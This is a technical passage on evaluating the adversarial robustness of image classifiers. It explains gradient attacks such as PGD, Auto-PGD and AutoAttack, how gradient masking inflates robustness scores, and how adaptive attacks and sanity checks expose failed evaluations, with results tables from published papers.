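Gradient attacks differ in step size, number of steps, number of starting points and the loss they maximise. One bad setting can make an attack fail, and a setting that works on one model may not work on another. A failed attack is therefore evidence of robustness only once the evaluator has ruled out poor settings as the reason.

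### From one signed step to PGD

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss at the clean image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Where the loss bends, the gradient at the clean image may point the wrong way long before the step ends.

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Random start: add to every pixel value a random number between −ε and ε.
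2. Step: compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by the step size η in the direction of its sign.
3. Projection: bring any value that is now more than ε from the original back to that limit, and any value outside the range 0 to 1 back inside it.
4. Repetition: go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

For example, PGD might attack a pixel with value 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, using a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If the random start moves the pixel to 105 and the gradient stays positive, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient there turns negative, the next step takes it back to 106. FGSM would have moved the pixel to 108 in one step and stopped. For an ℓ2 budget, PGD moves a fixed distance along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the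 budget.

An evaluator can run PGD again from a new random start. Each such run is called a restart, and the image counts as broken if any run succeeds.

Step size and number of steps together limit how far an attack can move a pixel value. The short CIFAR-10 attack that Mosbach and colleagues used as their starting point took ten steps of 2 levels each, within a budget of 16 levels either side of the original value. It could move a value by at most 20 levels in a range 32 levels wide, so a value that started 16 levels below the original could end no more than 4 levels above it.

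### What larger steps and more restarts found

Mosbach and colleagues ran the same experiment on MNIST with a budget of 76.5 levels. They trained the logit-squeezing and clean-logit-pairing models with added noise and attacked 1,000 test images. Step sizes in the table are in levels.

| Training | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
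| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The loss surfaces of the regularised models had many local peaks. An attack with small steps tends to climb the nearest peak and stay there, while large steps, such as 50 levels within a budget of 76.5, can jump between peaks.

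Of the 65.6 points that the logit-squeezing model lost, the larger and more numerous steps account for 31.6 and the restarts for 34.0. On CIFAR-10, the steps accounted for most of the loss. With 400 steps of 4 levels from a single start, the logit-squeezing model fell to 7.0%, losing 20.0 of the 25.3 points it lost in all. The adversarially trained model was at 7.6% before the restarts, within a point of its final score, and the clean-logit-pairing model fell from 2.8% to 0.4% before the restarts and to zero after them. Nobody could have known beforehand which setting would matter more on each dataset.

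Restarts help when only a few starting points lead to an adversarial example. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 restarts on single MNIST images and marked the value −ln(0.1), about 2.3. A loss above 2.3 means the model gives the correct digit a probability below 0.1, so it must give one of the other nine digits a higher probability and misclassify the image. On some images, only a small share of the runs exceeded 2.3. If one start in a thousand succeeds, a single run misses the adversarial example 99.9% of the time, and 100 runs all miss it 90% of the time. With 10,000 runs, the chance that all of them miss it is about 1 in 22,000.

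The last two rows of the table show that restarts alone can change a ranking. Adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to gain 1.4 points under the short attack and 1.1 under the longer one, but it lost 2.3 points with 10,000 restarts. That loss is only 23 images, so sampling noise may explain part of it.

The reversal was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the attacks aimed at a random wrong class. Kannan and colleagues had released a network fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing. It scored 31.8% under the short attack, while an adversarially trained network scored 25.5%. Under an attack with 400 steps and 100 restarts, their scores fell to 3.6% and 16.3% respectively.

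### When cross-entropy leaves nothing to follow

More steps do not help if the gradient is zero. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient equals the gradient of the logit gap multiplied by a factor that depends only on the gap g between the correct class and its rival:

1 − p_y = 1 / (1 + eᵍ)

For a gap of 10, the factor is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a small factor alone does not weaken them. For a gap of 110, the factor is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the factor to zero. The attack then has no gradient sign to follow and stays at its starting point.

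Rounding can distort the gradient well before that. Once the gap passes about 17, p_y is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1. The correct class's term then drops out of the gradient, which points only towards raising the rival's logit and no longer towards lowering the correct one. Multiplying the logits by eleven leaves the predictions unchanged but turns a gap of 10 into one of 110.

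In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the gradient vanished in a published CIFAR-10 network, trained by Atzmon and colleagues, with 81.30% clean accuracy. They attacked it with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum (which carries part of the previous step into the next). With cross-entropy, all six left exactly 78.94% robust accuracy. With a different loss, they left between 40.21% and 42.30%. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack also restored the gradient.

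The loss that worked was the margin loss, also known as the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner:

margin = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

It is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, with no probability factor to shrink it. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, however, so extreme scaling could in principle cause numerical trouble here too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the distance between the largest and third-largest logits:

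DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 12 and the other two classes have 2 and −8. The margin loss is −10 and the DLR loss is −10/20 = −0.5. After multiplication by eleven, the logits are 132, 22 and −88, the margin loss is −110, and the DLR loss is still −0.5.

Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best general-purpose version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Although the last two averages are almost equal, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR on individual networks and never more than 5 points stronger. Cross-entropy did worst on a network by Pang and colleagues with 93.52% clean accuracy, where an attack on cross-entropy left 89.48% robust accuracy and a similar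 attack on DLR left 0.49%.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Using the same step size for every model does not make a comparison fair. Croce and Hein's results include two CIFAR-10 defences that they attacked at 8/255, using 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with five restarts. Mustafa and colleagues' defence restricts the network's internal features, while Chan and colleagues' regularises the Jacobian.

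| Step size | Restricted features | Jacobian regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 17.04% | 1.89% |
| ε/4 | 13.79% | 1.89% |
| 2ε | 4.39% | 9.67% |

The first network's accuracy under attack is 15 points higher than the second's at the smallest step size and 5 points lower at the largest. A stronger set of attacks reduced their accuracy to 0.28% and 0.26%, so neither network was robust enough to make a ranking meaningful.

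Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed to remove this choice, starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when progress slows. It checks progress at fixed points that come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, the checks fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. At the first check, that means fewer than 17 of the 22.
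- The last check left the step size alone, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

Each time the step size is halved, the search resumes from the best point found so far. The early steps are large enough to explore the whole budget, and the steps then shrink to refine the best candidate. Each update combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement, and this momentum smooths the path. The user sets only the number of steps.

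On the same 43 networks, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. This was a demanding test because the best PGD version was chosen separately for each network. Where Auto-PGD lost, the winner was mostly PGD with a large fixed step of 2ε, on networks whose loss surfaces make local search fail. Croce and Hein also observed that the loss soon stopped increasing under fixed-step PGD, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

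### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR, with one run of 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which also follows gradients but looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It too runs against nine target classes.
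- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the model's scores, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Targeting each class in turn takes nine times as much computation as a single run, but it can greatly lower the measured robust accuracy. On one network by Kim and Wang, robust accuracy was 48.41% under Auto-PGD with the plain DLR loss and five restarts, and 35.93% under the targeted version.

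Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 for 8. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, including the two regularisers CURE and LLR. "Adversarial interpolation" is a training method by Zhang and Xu.

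| Network | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CURE | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 38.97% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| LLR | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| Jacobian regulariser (Chan) | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
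| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |

The last column shows that the original evaluations overstated robustness by very different amounts. The figures for adversarial training and CURE fell by about 3 points each, while the figure for adversarial interpolation fell by 32, from almost 22 points above adversarial training to nearly 8 below it. LLR's figure did not fall, because it had already been evaluated using an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps. The comparison is less clean for Chan's network, which Croce and Hein had to retrain from the published code. The column does not rank the training methods, because the networks have different architectures.

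No single component of AutoAttack would have been enough. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while the other three each fell at least 59 points behind on some network. Even the full AutoAttack is not always strong enough. It left 18.50% accuracy on a network by Xiao and colleagues, whose activation function keeps only the largest values in each layer and so makes the output discontinuous. Square Attack alone, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, which seems right.

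The top network on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The second entry is the same network with an operation called MeanSparse added to its activations after training. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 75.28%, which Bunzel reports as the figure for the most robust model. Auto-PGD then lowered this to 73.10% by using BPDA, a technique that replaces an awkward operation with a smoother one when computing gradients. MeanSparse had appeared to add 1.6 points of robustness under AutoAttack, but the stronger attack left the modified network 0.6 points below the original's AutoAttack score. RobustBench also records that, on CIFAR-100, the same technique lowered the MeanSparse network from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66% of the unmodified network.

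On ImageNet at 4/255, the highest AutoAttack score that Bunzel lists is 62.12%, again for a MeanSparse model. That survey of RobustBench includes no models newer than 2024, so unlisted models may do better. Scores also have a ceiling below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which CIFAR-10 robustness levelled off near 90% as models and datasets grew, partly because some of the perturbed images fooled people too.

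### Equal budgets for attacks

Researchers who propose an attack often give it more computation than the attacks they compare it with. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under a common limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image. An ordinary PGD step uses one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps. Counting passes instead of steps matters because some attacks need more passes per step than others.

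For each image they took the smallest perturbation that any attack had found, and used these to draw a best-known robustness curve. An attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes:

score = (ρε₀ − A_attack) / (ρε₀ − A_best)

Here ρ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, and each A is the area under a curve up to ε₀. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best-known perturbation on every image.

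On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations, targeted Auto-PGD averaged 97.6% over five networks, plain Auto-PGD 97.5% and FGSM 62.9%. Implementations of the same attack also differed in strength. On ImageNet, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss. Another library ran Auto-PGD with five restarts instead of one. Restarts are useful when they add to the steps, but the number of passes was fixed, so they replaced steps and the search ran out of passes before it could reach small perturbations. With ℓ1 perturbations, which limit the sum of all the changes, this version scored 26%, against 90.9% for the original.

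The scores for separate networks are more relevant to comparing regularisers. The scores below are for ℓ∞ attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks. One uses a form of adversarial training that also controls the network's confidence, and the other is a version of the Xiao defence.

| Attack | Confidence-calibrated training | Largest-values activation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, original code | 99.0% | 93.2% |
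| FAB, original code | 98.1% | 0.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 0.6% | 81.4% |

An evaluator who used only FAB would get a nearly perfect estimate for the first network and a worthless one for the second. Using only that implementation of Carlini–Wagner would reverse these results. All these runs had the same limit of 2,000 passes.

### An attack with the wrong goal

Extra computation also doesn't help when the attack optimises the wrong objective. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined defences that give the network a second, "dummy" output for each class, so a CIFAR-10 network has twenty outputs. Training pushes perturbed cat images towards the "dummy cat" output, which is converted to "cat" in the final answer. An ordinary attack tries to push the cat logit below the highest other logit. That is usually the dummy cat logit, so the attack meets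 its objective while the model's final answer stays correct.

DAWA, an adaptive attack for this one family of defences, lowers both outputs together. For K real classes, it maximises

w · CE(z/g, y) + (1 − w) · CE(z/g, y + K)

where CE is cross-entropy and y + K is the dummy partner of class y. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and moves towards whichever of the two outputs is currently larger. The divisor g is the gap between the two largest logits, which the attack treats as a constant. Dividing by it sets the leading gap to 1, so in the two-class formula above the gradient factor is always about 0.27. That removes the underflow problem as well.

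Yu and colleagues tested three versions of the defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each built on a different form of adversarial training. The 1,000-step attack also targets specific wrong classes.

| Training combined with dummy classes | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| Consistency training | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
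| MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |

The networks rank in opposite orders under AutoAttack and DAWA. On the first network, DAWA beat AutoAttack's final result within three steps, whereas 100 steps of ordinary PGD had left accuracy at 62.71%. Most regularisers don't change the output layer, so they don't hinder attacks in this way. An evaluator should still check that the attack's definition of success matches the model's final answer.

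### When to stop

No fixed attack setting suits every model, so the evaluator should strengthen the attack on each model until its robust accuracy stops falling. The evaluator should record results for each image and count an image as broken once any attack succeeds, so that measured accuracy cannot rise as attacks are added. One round of strengthening might double the number of steps, multiply the restarts by ten, try other step sizes, and switch between cross-entropy, the margin loss and targeted DLR. The evaluator should stop when a whole round breaks fewer new images than a tolerance chosen in advance, which should be small compared with the gap between the models. If the last round still lowers one model's accuracy by 2 points, the results cannot support a ranking based on a 1-point lead.

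By this rule, Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST evaluation was unfinished even for the adversarially trained model, which lost 4.7 points in the last round. Its true robust accuracy could be well below 88.0%. Going further would have taken a lot of computation, because 10,000 restarts of 200 steps already require two million gradient computations for every image that survives. Later rounds can skip images on which an earlier attack succeeded, so most of the computation is spent on the models that resist best.

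The rule will often lead to more computation on one model than on another. This is reasonable, since the purpose is to bring each estimate close to its true value, and some models take more work. But it leaves room for bias, because an evaluator may search harder for weaknesses in a rival's model than in their own. Evaluators can partly guard against this by taking any attack that breaks new images on one model and running it on all the others.

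Robust accuracy can also level off too high. The Atzmon network stayed at 78.94% under six versions of PGD, and only a change of loss brought it down to about 40%. So a stable result after adding only steps and restarts is not enough to justify ending the evaluation. Even AutoAttack, which uses two losses, targeted runs and a gradient-free search, left the dummy-class network at 58.61%, and its accuracy halved once the attack was given the right goal.

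## How can one tell a robust model from a failed attack?

A robustness score that has stopped falling may still be far too high, so an evaluator also needs evidence about the attack, such as whether it converged and whether the gradients helped it find adversarial examples.

### How gradients become useless

Gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them, was once common in published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Masking took three forms, each with its own remedy:

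- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A defence may round pixel values or compress the image as a JPEG, and such steps have no useful derivative. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the step barely changes the image, the approximation can simply be "no change".
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model, so a single gradient reflects one random draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws.
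- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations, such as an optimisation loop that cleans the image. The attacker can rewrite the problem in variables that avoid differentiating through the loop.

Gradient shattering can be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers trained on voting data whose gradients were exactly zero because floating-point arithmetic had rounded their confidence to 1. A modified DLR loss made the attack work again.

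Most regularisers add no rounding, randomness or loops, so the trained model is an ordinary differentiable network. But a network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, which is harder to spot because no component looks suspicious.

### Attacks that should succeed in a known order

Several checks compare two attacks, one of which ought to do better. Athalye and colleagues list five:

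- Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones. PGD can correct its direction after every step and FGSM cannot, so if FGSM breaks more images, PGD has probably become stuck at a local peak of the loss.
- White-box attacks should beat attacks that see only outputs, because a white-box attacker could always ignore the gradients and run the other attack.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points in the budget should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
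- A larger budget should never lower the success rate, since it contains every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Auto-PGD broke this rule on one of the voting networks.
- Accuracy should reach zero at a very large budget.

The last check works because the limit on true robust accuracy at a large budget is known in advance. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must give all these grey images the same label. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so true robust accuracy there is at most 10%. At a budget of 1, any image can become any other, and true robust accuracy is zero for any model that uses more than one label. If a model's measured accuracy under attack is still 30% at that budget, the attack has failed on 30% of the images.

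Another check compares the computed gradient with finite differences. For pixel value i, the evaluator measures

[L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ changes that value alone and h is a small step. If the two disagree at a tiny h, the gradient computation is faulty. If they agree there but disagree when h is about one pixel level, the gradient is correct but describes too small a neighbourhood to guide an attack. A full estimate for one CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 forward passes, so evaluators usually change pixels in groups.

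PGD can also be run with finite-difference estimates of the gradient. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) tests this on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Their accuracy was 9 to 13 percentage points higher under the finite-difference version than under ordinary PGD, as one would expect from a cruder gradient. On a network with masked gradients, described below, accuracy was 88% under ordinary PGD but 5% under the finite-difference version.

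### Has the attack converged?

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how much further the attack could raise the loss if the loss were linear around the point where it stopped. For a perturbed image xᵏ, reached after k steps from the clean image x,

FOSC(xᵏ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ⟨x + δ − xᵏ, ∇L(xᵏ)⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Under an ℓ∞ budget this equals

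ε‖∇L(xᵏ)‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x, ∇L(xᵏ)⟩

For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, the attack can change each by up to 8 levels, and the loss at the final point changes by 0.03 per level of the first value and −0.01 per level of the second. The first term is 8 × (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.32. If the attack has moved the values by 8 and −8, the second term is also 0.32 and the FOSC is zero. If it has moved them by 8 and 0, the FOSC is 0.08, because lowering the second value by 8 levels would still raise the loss by about that much.

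A large FOSC is good evidence that the attack stopped too early or was oscillating on a rough loss surface. A small FOSC is weaker evidence that the attack found the highest loss, since the measure is zero at any local peak and also wherever the gradient vanishes, as it does in the saturated networks on which cross-entropy attacks never move. FOSC also shrinks with the gradient, so a regulariser that penalises gradients lowers it whether or not the attack has converged. Dividing FOSC by ε‖∇L(xᵏ)‖₁ removes this dependence on scale, provided the gradient isn't zero.

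*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses FOSC in a screening step before computationally intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations flagged for masking were flagged correctly. The other 8% were false alarms, but the paper's figure doesn't show how many masked models the screening missed.

Measures of how smoothly an attack proceeds are even less reliable. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) adversarially trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, the first with a budget of 0.1 and the second with 0.2. At the first step of a PGD attack with budget 0.1, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second. Yet the second was slightly more robust at that budget (75.3% accuracy against 73.0%) and far more robust at 0.2 (68.2% against 8.4%). Gradients that change direction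 therefore do not prove masking. Durgule also found that the two networks' loss curves were nearly alike, but measured them at 0.1, where the accuracies are nearly alike too.

### Six failures and their fixes

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) turned such checks into automatic tests, each for one way a gradient attack can go wrong.

| Failure | Sign | Fix |
|---|---|---|
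| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | The loss varies by 10% or more on average within a tiny distance of the image | EOT |
| Implementation error | The last point is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best point found |
| Attack not converged | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or another step size |
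| Attack not adapted to the defence | The perturbation fools the surrogate but not the real model | A loss or surrogate that includes every part of the defence |
| Unreachable misclassification | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Another loss |

In 2022, the PGD code in four popular attack libraries had an implementation error that made it return the final point of the search, even if an earlier point was an adversarial example. An evaluator using that code would have counted some images as robust even though the attack had found adversarial examples for them.

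Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to seven published defences, using 100 images for each. Defensive distillation, which trains a network to give extremely confident answers, triggered the tests for missing gradients and unreachable misclassification. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 1% once the attack used the logits directly. Repairing the attack on the largest-values activation lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%, but two tests still fired on some images, so even 9% may be too high. No test fired on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one.

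A failed test is harder to interpret when the model has held up well. The test with no limit on the perturbation failed on at least two of ten images for each of six robust classifiers, most of them from RobustBench. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. This seems too strong, since an attack may get stuck far from the original image and still search thoroughly within 8/255. The result is a good reason to attack those models harder, but it does not show that their scores are wrong. Pintor and colleagues also point out that passing all six tests does not prove a score right.

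### The same training recipe with and without masking

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that trains a model to give similar outputs on clean and attacked inputs, is a standard comparison method for new regularisers. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that it sometimes masks gradients by chance. These two CIFAR-100 runs used the same settings, including a perturbation budget of 8/255, and differed only in the random seed.

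| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Choosing between the runs by ten-step PGD would favour the unstable one, which also has better clean accuracy but only half the other run's robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Comparing white-box with black-box attacks exposes the problem, because Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, leaves the unstable run with less than half the accuracy that PGD leaves.

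Li and colleagues called a run unstable when its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. At their default setting, with strength α = 3 and batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs were unstable. All ten were unstable with batches of 128, and none were with batches of 512. Raising α to 6 left one unstable run in ten with batches of 128 and none with larger batches, whereas at α = 1 every run was unstable. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where it appeared in one of six runs at α = 1 and in none at higher strengths.

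The dependence on α can mislead an evaluator who is tuning it. Li and colleagues ran a further experiment that lowered the learning rate during training, and they averaged three runs at each strength.

| Strength α | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73% | 28.80% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 58.60% | 28.49% | 22.86% |
| 6 | 55.72% | 29.40% | 24.40% |

α = 1 has almost no robustness under AutoAttack, even though it looks better than α = 6 in the first two columns of scores, where it has seven points more clean accuracy and only 0.6 points less robustness.

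In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 while accuracy under PGD barely moved. Around the jumps in FOSC, accuracy on the perturbed training images came close to accuracy on the clean ones and at times exceeded it, so the training attack had stopped finding harmful perturbations. The network had apparently learned to defeat that attack, which is a risk with any consistency term. Some runs recovered on their own after a large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding noise to the images in the next ten batches whenever FOSC passed a threshold. With the same seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, level with the regular runs.

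### Weak models that pass the checks

Some models with masked gradients are harder to detect. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks on single-step adversarial examples with a large random start. As they increased the amount of label smoothing, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0% to about 75%. The effect was much smaller when the training attack took ten steps. They also found that two published defences that use heavy label smoothing generally pass the checks of Athalye and colleagues, but still lose a good deal of accuracy to an attack guided by a surrogate's gradients.

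Boytsov and colleagues built a model that defeats both gradient and black-box attacks. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the cleaning network adversarially for at most one epoch at a very small learning rate. Every part is differentiable, but the gradients are nearly useless. They then combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one at random each time it processes an image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a standard ResNet-18 classifier.

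| Attack | One model with front end | Ensemble of three with front ends | Ensemble of three without front ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 88% | 89% | 2% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 74% | 76% |
| Finite-difference PGD | 5% | 64% | 66% |
| PGD that skips the front end's gradient | 0% | 3% | – |

The front end stops the gradient attack, and the random choice of model hampers Square Attack and the finite-difference attack. Square Attack keeps a change if the score improves, but the score may improve only because a different model produced it. A finite difference subtracts one output from another, and two times in three those outputs come from different models. Either defence alone leaves the model exposed to some standard attack.

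The effect was larger when the classifier behind the front end had some adversarial training, with a budget of 2/255. The randomised ensemble then kept 90.8% accuracy under the randomised version of AutoAttack combined with Square Attack. The best AutoAttack score the paper lists from RobustBench at the time is 71.1%, almost 20 points lower, although the leaderboard does not accept randomised models. Gradient attacks alone left accuracy at 92.4%, so adding Square Attack lowered it by only 1.6 points and gave little sign of masking. But when Boytsov and colleagues computed perturbations on the classifiers without their front ends and applied them to the full ensemble, accuracy fell to 18.2%. With 500 test images, the margins of error are about 3 points.

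Evaluators of regularisers may introduce randomness by accident if they leave a PyTorch model in training mode. Dropout then stays on and disables random units at each pass, so the model behaves much like a randomised ensemble. Passing the same image through the model twice and comparing the logits is enough to detect this.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence published in 2024, passed another informal test. Attacks on it with no limit on the size of the perturbation produced patterns that looked like the target class, which many researchers associate with robust models. The defence makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, classifies from several layers of the network, and combines the answers with a rule called CrossMax. This rule subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest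 remaining score from that class's scores, and takes the third-highest result for each class.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the attack from the original evaluation on a problem with a known answer. They replaced the network's last layer with one trained so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. A competent attack should succeed on every image, but this one succeeded on 60%. Unlike the comparisons between attacks, this test does not need a second attack that works. But it alters the model, so an attack that passes may still fail on the original model.

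They then strengthened the attack in stages, using 100 test images and a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more random draws and a margin-type loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

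Taking the better of this attack and a version of Auto-PGD brought the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. Replacing CrossMax made the largest difference on CIFAR-10 after the first PGD run. The perturbations computed on the simplified copy also fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

An evaluation can also make a robust model look weak by using perturbations that exceed the budget. An earlier version of the same paper overstated how badly the defence failed, because a bug measured each stage's budget from the end of the previous stage and made the perturbations up to ten times too large. One of the defence's designers found the error. Zhang and colleagues now save the perturbed images to disk and use a separate script to check them against the budget and the original model. Every comparison should include this check.

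### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, based on how that defence works and where it could hide adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues explain that standard attacks are not enough because their developers tuned them on existing defences, so the default settings may work poorly against a new one. Removing CrossMax from the gradient computation makes an attack adaptive, but running AutoAttack with more restarts does not.

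An adaptive attack can still be a weak one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which came with an adaptive evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using techniques already in the literature. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence.

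They read the paper and the code, formed a hypothesis about why the published attack had failed, wrote a loss that gradient descent could optimise, and revised it after each attempt. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. Most used a single well-chosen loss against the whole defence, or against the one or two components that mattered. Where gradients remained poor, an attack using only the model's scores or labels sometimes optimised the loss better.

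They also ask that the loss be consistent, meaning that a higher value always brings the attack closer to success. Many losses, including cross-entropy, are inconsistent. Suppose that at one point a three-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. The model classifies this point correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. At another point, it gives the correct class 0.45 and the others 0.55 and 0. It misclassifies this point, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that kept the point with the highest cross-entropy would discard the adversarial example, while one that used the margin loss would keep it.

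They also found that many defences combining adversarial training with another component were less robust than adversarial training alone. New regularisers are commonly presented in such combinations. If the added component weakens the attack used in training, the model never learns to resist strong perturbations. Such a regulariser therefore has to be compared with adversarial training alone, and both models have to be tested with an attack that handles the component.

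A regulariser that leaves the architecture unchanged adds no component for an attack to bypass, so adapting the attack means countering the regulariser's likely side effects. For example, the attacker might rescale logits that the regulariser has squeezed, or attack a consistency-trained model with a different loss and many more steps than the attack used in training.

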